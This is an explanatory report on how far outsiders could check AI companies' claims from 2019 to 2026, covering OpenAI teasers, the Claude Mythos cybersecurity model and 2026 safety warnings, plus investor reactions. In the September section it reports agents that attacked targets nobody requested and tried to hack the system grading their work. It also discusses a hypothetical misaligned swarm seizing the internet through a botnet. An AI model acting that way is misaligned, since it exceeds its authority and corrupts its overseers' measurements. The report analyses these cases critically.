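Altman had encouraged such rumours before the leak. In September 2023, after an anonymous account claimed that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, he repeated the claim on Reddit, then edited his comment to say he was joking. In early November he said that language models needed another breakthrough to reach AGI. On 16 November he told a summit of world leaders that he had recently been in the room when his colleagues pushed "the veil of ignorance back". A listener could have taken this to mean that OpenAI had made the missing breakthrough, but Altman had said nothing that would later prove false.

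Some hints did precede products. On 7 August 2024, Sam Altman posted "i love summer in the garden" on X, which followers who knew the leaked code name Strawberry understood as a teaser. OpenAI released o1 five weeks later. People who didn't know the code name would have learned nothing about a product from the post.

Altman's first post of 2025 was a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side". Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025) defined the singularity as technology moving beyond human control, which is darker than the usual definition. The rumours of a secret AGI, which Altman later denied, spread over the next fortnight. Noam Brown, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, complained on X about "lots of vague AI hype". On 20 January Altman, who had contributed to the hype, wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again"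 and told followers to cut their expectations "100x", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025).

At the end of that month OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that did well at mathematics and programming for its price. The release was consistent with Altman's denial and fell far short of the rumours. The flat denial was the useful part of his post, since "100x" was no more testable than the original hint because expectations of AGI can't be measured numerically.

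Altman's forecast in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", did much better. He wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Fortune (2025) reported that some readers accused him of shameless hype, but by October 2026 OpenAI's models had proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before. The forecast didn't specify what counts as an insight, but it gave a year and a kind of ability, so readers could check it.

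Altman's announcement in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived was much harder to check. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the term, expected people and computers to merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). By that definition Altman was about two decades early, but he had not committed to it.

### GPT-5

Altman both raised and lowered expectations of GPT-5. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge complained in early 2024 that he had promised products that would make GPT-4 "look very quaint", then told journalists at Davos that GPT-5 "will be okay". In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that GPT-5 had instantly answered a question he could not answer himself, and that he had felt useless beside it. The day before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*.

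OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject, but many users thought it was a small improvement or a step backwards. OpenAI had removed older models that people were attached to, and restored one of them for paying customers within days. A fault in the software that decides how much computation a question gets made the new model's answers worse on the first day. About a week later, Altman spent hours answering reporters' questions over dinner, which The Verge covered in *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*.

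GPT-5's measured performance was more favorable than its reviews. METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes. That was the longest METR had measured. The teasers had led people to expect a leap, but the result was close to the existing trend, which was already steep.

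Disappointed users could then make the opposite mistake and underestimate progress. Some commentators took the launch as a sign that AI progress was stalling, and some officials in Washington took it as evidence against imminent AGI. Neither conclusion followed from METR's estimate. The launch showed that a picture of the Death Star had been a poor guide to what was coming, but judging the speed of progress requires measurements over time.

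### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, lists on a website that marks each as solved or open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he did not know of a published solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Weil deleted his post.

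Weil's claim was false but specific. It gave a number, named a public list and described the problems as unsolved, so the person who kept the list could refute it within days. A phrase like "near the singularity" is too vague to refute this way. The correction also drew attention away from the system's ability to find forgotten solutions in scattered and sometimes foreign-language papers. That ability saves mathematicians a lot of work, and an accurate announcement would have impressed many of them.

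In January 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, reported that AI tools had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less by themselves. Anyone who had concluded from the mistake in Weil's post that AI could only find existing solutions to such problems was out of date within three months.

### Claims that held up

In July 2025, three months before Weil's post, OpenAI announced a result that looked just as easy to doubt. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the strongest secondary-school students. The model solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. It worked within the contest's time limits, without internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

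OpenAI withheld the model and said it would release nothing as strong at mathematics for several months. It did not say how much computation the result had needed. Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded the proofs, and the contest's organisers did not. Tao warned at the time that results like this depend heavily on the conditions, such as how many attempts a system gets and who picks the best one.

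But OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, and the contest's own coordinators had marked Gemini's answers. Strong olympiad results continued in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 97.6 per cent on the US Mathematical Olympiad, up from 42.3 per cent for its previous model, according to The Decoder's comparison of Mythos Preview with GPT-2.

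On 6 October 2026 OpenAI went much further and posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The withdrawals happened quickly because the arguments were public. About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

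Outsiders could not use the model, but they did learn roughly how often it failed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made some progress on about one in eleven. Without the total, a reader who heard "372 problems" might think the model could solve whatever it was given. The low success rate doesn't diminish the achievement, since mathematicians had failed to answer most of these questions.

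### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

| Claim | What OpenAI withheld | What outsiders later found | Too much or too little? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Full model, data and training code | Convincing text, little early misuse | Ability about right, danger too much too soon |
| Q*, November 2023 (leak) | Everything | A reasoning model ten months later | Ability too little, danger too much |
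| "Near the singularity", January 2025 | Any definite claim | A small reasoning model that month | Cannot be scored; the rumours were far too much |
| GPT-5 teasers, July and August 2025 | Test results until launch | A strong model, close to the trend | Too much |
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | Nothing that mattered | Solutions already in the literature | Too much |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Model and computing cost | Proofs held up, and a rival matched the score | About right |
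| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Model | Three withdrawn over a sign error | About right |

The last column is a poor measure of how often AI companies exaggerate, because these cases became famous for reasons connected to how they turned out. Embarrassing mistakes and historic proofs make good stories, but a hint that leads to a slightly better product a month later does not.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a company gives 100 hints, of which 80 prove accurate and 20 misleading. If reporters remember half of the misleading hints and one in twenty of the accurate ones, the public record will contain ten misleading hints and four accurate ones. Anyone relying on that record would conclude that 71 per cent of the company's hints were misleading, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

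The bias can also favour the company. OpenAI chose to announce its Olympiad result, but a laboratory whose model had solved only one of the six problems could have kept quiet. Hints about projects that a company later abandons rarely get a follow-up article, so these exaggerations are missing from the record. Vague hints are also easy to match with later developments. Altman's remark about the veil of ignorance now looks like a reference to Q*, but another advance would have fitted it almost as well.

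All seven rows concern one company, so they are weak evidence about Google, Anthropic or the Chinese developers. They are better evidence that claims are easier to correct when the wording is definite and the material is public. Readers could correct the claims about the Erdős problems and the 722 manuscripts within days for that reason, but the rumour that Altman had lost his job over a dangerous discovery was still circulating when Toner testified two and a half years later.

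## What did AI companies warn of in 2026, and how much could outsiders check?

In 2026 the best-known claims about unreleased models came from Anthropic, and most were warnings. In April the company held back a model because it was skilled at breaking into software. In the autumn its staff and chief executive warned of much worse dangers from models that nobody had built yet. Outsiders could check much of the first warning but very little of the later ones.

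### How Claude Mythos became known

The public learned of Claude Mythos by accident, when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post naming the new model in a publicly searchable data store. A spokesperson confirmed that early customers were testing the model and called it "a step change" in performance. In a second article that day, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the files were early drafts and did not involve its core infrastructure or customer data.

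For twelve days, outsiders had only the model's name and the phrase "a step change." Nobody can test that claim without knowing which earlier model and which tests the speaker has in mind.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

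Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it intended to refine them on a less risky model. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers wrote that they worried most about what the model could do after finding a flaw. It could turn flaws into working attack tools and link several tools into a complete attack.

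Anthropic gave defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it began moving members into a wider scheme with three levels of access, for which security professionals could apply.

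### What Anthropic published in April, and what it left out

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a long technical post published on the day of the announcement, describes how Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. They had each copy of the model focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Each copy could run the program to test its guesses. A final copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting.

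Their main example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver tells the sender which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD did not check where such a report began, so an attacker could name a starting point about two billion positions from the real one. The arithmetic then overflowed, and the point counted as both before the missing data and after everything the receiver had acknowledged. As a result, OpenBSD tried to write to a memory address that did not exist, and crashed. The code is public and the maintainers had already fixed the flaw, so any competent programmer could check the explanation that day.

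Another example was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. The announcement stressed that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the flaw was not critical and would probably be hard to exploit. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have thought it more serious.

Anthropic also published comparisons between Mythos Preview and its earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. On CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Outsiders can run CyberGym, but only on models they have access to.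 The accompanying system card, a document in which developers publish a model's test results, covered alignment and safety as well as cybersecurity (Anthropic).

Most of the evidence for "thousands" of flaws was missing for a legitimate reason, since over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

As a partial remedy, Anthropic published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company already had that text in April. Until then, the hash is no evidence that the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting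 the flaw to the software's maintainers, so there is no deadline for flaws it has not yet reported.

Defenders also needed to know the false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real, to judge how much of their time thousands of reports would waste. Carlini and colleagues reported no false positives in FFmpeg, where a standard tool detects memory errors automatically. They also said that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Neither result gives a false-positive rate for the thousands of other findings.

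Anthropic projected from those 198 reports that it had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But its procedure was to send the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest.

### What outside checks found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview with its own exercises. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which require it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

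AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

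These tests are the best independent evidence for the warning, because Anthropic did not design them. But the simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

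AISI did not check the number of flaws, which outsiders can judge only as Anthropic discloses them. Anthropic opened a public ledger of these disclosures on 22 May but did not update it until September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). In November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026), published by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) both covered the November count.

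| Anthropic's figures | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Published in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

The 217 fixes amount to 0.6 per cent of the candidates, but most of the candidates had never reached a maintainer. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026), Anthropic wrote that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand and that this manual review was the bottleneck. Of the flaws in the November count that Anthropic had reported, excluding those withdrawn or marked as duplicates, about 4 per cent had fixes.

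The fix count is still low, perhaps because maintainers, many of them volunteers, have more reports than they can handle or consider the flaws minor, or because Anthropic is slow to record fixes. A real flaw that nobody has fixed would also support Anthropic's case for keeping the model from attackers. The fix count is therefore good evidence of how much Glasswing had achieved, but weak evidence of whether the April claim was true.

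The duplicates and withdrawals are more relevant to quality. If they all belong to the 7,349 published entries, as the totals suggest, they make up 28 per cent of the ledger. Anthropic put its true-positive rate, the share of findings that are real, at 94.2 per cent, and VulnCheck questioned how Anthropic had counted the duplicates and withdrawals. Both figures could be right, since a duplicate may be a real flaw that somebody has already reported, though reporting it again would not help the maintainer.

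VulnCheck also reported that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received through Anthropic's new scanning service as not being vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may be ordinary bugs that don't affect security, but maintainers still had to read them.

The ledger leaves out the flaws that partners find in their own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found part of the criticism justified and part based on a reading that the figures do not support. KIberblick pointed out that outsiders can see only the open-source work, and that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own software without telling anyone. Anthropic said in June that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If so, the ledger greatly understates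 what the model found, but only the partners can confirm the number.

### The warnings of September

The warnings that came from Anthropic after OpenAI's August slowdown were about human survival, and they began with an employee.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stressed that Coxon did not call the safety work fake, but said it could not withstand the pressure to compete. He argued that researchers see the dangers and continue because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also worried that people underestimate what AI can do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about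 the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and giving up the equity is strong evidence that he was sincere. Whether he was right depends on what he saw inside the two companies, which outsiders cannot see.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that he thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

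Outsiders can test one part of his reply more easily than the other. Anthropic could refute the part about the plan by publishing one that other researchers find convincing. The probability is a personal estimate, and almost nothing that happens will confirm or refute it. Nobody will be left to check it if humanity does not survive the decade, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. If someone thinks Hubinger's 10 per cent and a sceptic's 1 per cent are equally likely to be right, the two figures imply survival chances of 90 and 99 per cent. After humanity survived, that person's confidence in Hubinger's figure should fall from 50 per cent to about 48.

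His estimate is still somewhat useful because it is precise enough for people to disagree with and shows what a senior insider believes, which helps anyone who suspected that staff privately dismiss the risk. But readers can't tell from it how he arrived at 10 per cent instead of 2 or 40.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also wrote that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded their work.

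Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) shortened this to a warning that swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei's claim was about what a swarm might be able to do if the misalignment persisted, but the short version reads more like a forecast of an event. The Q* story changed in a similar way as other outlets repeated it.

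The call won support quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call. Critics, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, saw the call as an attempt to concentrate power in Anthropic's hands.

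Agreeing on X that the industry should slow down takes very little effort. Giving outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, access similar to an employee's was a more useful commitment, because they could then verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said that OpenAI would give evaluators access too. Amodei called it the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Outsiders can ask the evaluators whether they are in place, and can judge the arrangement by whether the evaluators publish anything the companies would not welcome.

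### The training delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He again rejected a full stop to development as "infeasible and undesirable".

He also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails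 in new essay* that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay. The essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low.

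Both judgements can be true, because Amodei measured the delay against Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland measured it against the date when anyone has dangerous AI. Anthropic's research on better methods continues while the training run waits, and its competitors do not slow down. The delay could therefore shrink Anthropic's lead while doing little for everyone else's safety. Even then, it would be a sign that the company means what it says.

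Lifland expected more from a second measure in the essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland's group estimated that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The group estimated that the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. It was highly uncertain about these median estimates, and argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

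StanislavKrym (2026) shared the passage on the discussion site LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that this was more than a delay because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. The transfer is arguably a better signal than the delay, because a company already waiting for computing capacity could announce a delay without giving anything up.

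Outsiders had no copy of Anthropic's original schedule, so they could not tell on 30 November whether the run had been due to start that month. The embedded evaluators may be able to check by looking at plans from before the decision and at how Anthropic used its computers in December, if their access covers these records and they are free to publish what they find.

### Which statements could outsiders test?

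| Statement | When outsiders could test it | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview found old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg (7 April) | At the time | Public code and the maintainers' fixes |
| It is much better at attacks than earlier models (7 April) | At the time, for testers with access | Tests such as AISI's |
| It found thousands of serious flaws in major software (7 April) | Later, in part | The ledger and the documents behind the hashes; partners' own fixes stay hidden |
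| Similar abilities will soon spread to other developers (7 April) | Later | The same tests on rival models |
| OpenAI and Anthropic are not acting responsibly (Coxon, 8 September) | Not without inside access | Internal records, and agreement on what responsibility demands |
| AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade (Hubinger, 9 September) | Not at all | No single outcome could settle it |
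| A swarm could be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months (Amodei, 12 September) | Later, in part | Trials on closed networks |
| Evaluators will get employee-like access (Amodei, 12 September) | Later | The evaluators' own accounts |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks (Amodei, 30 November) | Later, if evaluators report on it | Earlier plans and computing records |
| The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days (AI Futures Project, 1 December) | Not directly | A world without the delay; readers can only examine the model's assumptions |

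The swarm warning is the hardest to classify. Amodei wrote only of what a swarm could be capable of, and he assumed that developers had failed to add guardrails, so he will not have been wrong if nobody has taken over the internet by September 2027. Evaluators could still test the claimed ability by releasing a swarm on a closed copy of a large, defended network and counting the machines it captures. AISI has said that its future tests will include defended networks, though a simulated company is far smaller than the whole internet. Amodei could have made the warning easier to judge by naming a test, such as the share of defended machines that a swarm of a given size would control after a week.

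## How do hints, leaks and warnings affect investors?

Investors often have to judge a company's claim long before anyone can test it, and they buy or sell based on that judgement. Share prices move within minutes of news, so researchers can measure investors' reactions more exactly than those of voters or officials. But prices also move for many unrelated reasons, so economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of one piece of news from the rest.

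### How an event study works

The researcher first estimates the return investors would have expected that day without the news. The estimate usually comes from several months of earlier trading, which show the share's beta, or how strongly it tends to move with the whole market. A share with a beta of 1.2 typically moves 1.2 per cent when the market moves 1 per cent. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

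Suppose a share falls 6 per cent on a day when the market falls 1 per cent. With a beta of 1.2, the market explains a fall of 1.2 per cent, so

abnormal return = −6 − (1.2 × −1) = −4.8 per cent.

Whether an abnormal return of −4.8 per cent is unusual depends on how volatile the share is. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a move that large happens by chance on fewer than two days in 100. If the standard deviation is 4 per cent, as it might be for an AI company, it happens on almost one day in four. Researchers therefore average the returns from many events. With 25 independent events, the noise in the average is a fifth of the noise in a single event.

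Events in AI are often not independent. When the shares of ten security companies fall on the same morning after the same article, the falls should be counted as closer to one observation than ten.

Subtracting the market's movement can also understate the effect of a warning, because AI-related companies make up a large part of the main indexes. If they make up 40 per cent of an index and a warning makes them fall 5 per cent while all other shares stay flat, the index falls 2 per cent. A researcher using a beta of 1.2 would then attribute 2.4 points of the companies' fall to the market and report an abnormal return of −2.6 per cent, about half of the real effect.

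### Reactions to AI news and to ".com"

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared US-listed companies whose staff did work that generative AI might take over or speed up with those whose staff did not. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more, or roughly 4 percentage points over ten trading days.

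*Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value* (Lui, Lee and Ngai, 2022) examined 62 US-listed companies that had announced investments in AI. Their share prices fell an average of 1.77 per cent on the day of the announcement, perhaps because investors doubted that the spending would pay off.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied bond yields in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). If people expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to kill them, they have less reason to save, and interest rates should rise. Around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, long-term yields on US government and corporate bonds fell instead, and stayed lower for weeks. In the economists' model, this means that investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The study is one of the few attempts to measure how investors see the largest risks, but its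 sample is small, and bond yields also respond to inflation figures and central banks.

None of these researchers sorted announcements by how vague they were. The closest test of a pure hint comes from the dotcom boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that changed to Internet-style names, such as those ending in ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. The companies' cumulative abnormal return (the sum of their daily abnormal returns) was about 74 per cent over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the Internet, and the researchers found no decline afterwards. Two of them later reported, with other colleagues, that companies which dropped such names after the crash gained about 64 per cent over 60 days.

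Investors learn almost nothing about a company's abilities from a new name, so gains that large are hard to justify. But many of the companies were small, and small companies' share prices move more easily than those of Microsoft or Nvidia.

Researchers could run a similar test on AI companies by collecting a few hundred claims, rating how specific each one was before looking at prices, and measuring abnormal returns after the claim and again after the product came out. If prices regularly rose after vague hints and fell back after the release, investors would be overreacting to the hints.

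### Mythos and the September warnings

Shares in cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike fell the day after Fortune's March report on Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that turned out to be unusually good at hacking. Investors had little basis for judging what the model meant for these companies. Its hacking ability might make their products obsolete, but it might also lead customers to buy more protection. Twelve days later, Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the partners that would get to use the model.

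The fall also came at a bad time for the whole market. The war on Iran was a month old, and investors had been selling software shares since February because they feared AI would replace the products. Security shares had already fallen that month after Anthropic released a tool that scans code for security flaws. Attributing the whole March fall to the leak would mistake some of this older worry for a reaction to the leak.

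The September warnings are even less suited to an event study. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on a Tuesday, and Evan Hubinger published his estimate of extinction risk the next day. Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared that Saturday, and rival laboratories endorsed it before the US stock market reopened on Monday. Monday's prices therefore reflected the essay, the endorsements and the weekend's other news. A window of several days around any one warning would also include the others.

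Shareholders could also read the warnings as either bad or good for profits, since they implied tighter regulation and slower releases but also that AI was improving very quickly. Chip or cloud-computing shares could therefore move little even if investors disagreed sharply. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger had said the risk from existing models was low and that his concern was superintelligence, a distinction that mattered to anyone valuing Anthropic's current products.

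### Companies without a share price

The companies that made the best-known claims were private when they made them. A private company gets a new valuation only when it sells shares, which may happen once or twice a year. In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The next official price came in November, when its public offering implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The September warnings, OpenAI's slowdown, months of revenue growth and the publication of Anthropic's finances all came between those dates, so nobody can tell how much each affected the valuation, which rose by about 55 per cent.

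Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer a rough substitute. Mowshowitz (2026) used them in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* to estimate that Anthropic lost about 4 per cent of its value on the news of its third-quarter revenue. The share prices of listed companies that own stakes in Anthropic are another substitute, but a weak one. If a stake in Anthropic makes up 5 per cent of a large company's value, a 10 per cent change in Anthropic's value should move that company's shares by only 0.5 per cent, which is less than many shares move on an ordinary day.

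Anthropic published its prospectus, part of a registration document called Form S-1, on 26 October. It set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the initial public offering as the largest on record. OpenAI, last valued at $852 billion, had published no prospectus by early December. When it announced its confidential filing in June, it said, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it", and added that a listing might be a while off, the Associated Press reported.

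A listing doesn't immediately solve the measurement problem. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price, while US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That gain may reflect a low offer price more than enthusiasm for the company, because banks usually set offer prices below what the market will pay. The economist Jay Ritter, who has tracked US offerings since 1980, puts the average first-day gain at around 19 per cent.

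On the second day, the estimate of Anthropic's own fall depended heavily on which company it was compared with. Shortly before the market opened on 20 November, *Anthropic Sinks 14% on Day Two as AI Sell-Off Spreads* (Moadel, 2026) reported falls of 14 per cent for Anthropic, 6 per cent for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, and 2 per cent for Amazon. Anthropic therefore fell 8 percentage points more than CoreWeave and 12 more than Amazon. Both comparisons assume that Anthropic did not cause the other falls. That may not hold, because Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described the listing as a widely watched proxy for AI shares in general.

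### A delay that raised the share price

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares opened roughly 7 per cent higher. At the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is a gain of about $105 billion. The rise came even though giving up six weeks in a close race might be expected to lower a company's value.

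Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful, or that Anthropic was less likely to cause a disaster that would ruin the company. They may also have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, which some experts thought overblown. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Anthropic published four papers on cryptography that Monday.

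Part of the news may also have been old. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If this was the same delay, attentive investors knew about it before they bought shares.

Researchers can't yet estimate an ordinary beta for Anthropic, because its shares had traded on only six days before the announcement. An opening price is also a poor measure of a full day's reaction. Other companies might still learn from the episode. If shareholders reward announced delays, a delay is no longer a costly signal, because a company that doesn't believe its own warnings would also gain from announcing one.

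### Reaction or mispricing?

An abnormal return shows that investors changed their minds, but they may have been right to do so. To show that they mispriced a share, a researcher needs an independent measure of its value. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out that every test of mispricing also tests the researcher's model of what the price should have been. If the model is wrong, a fairly priced share can appear mispriced.

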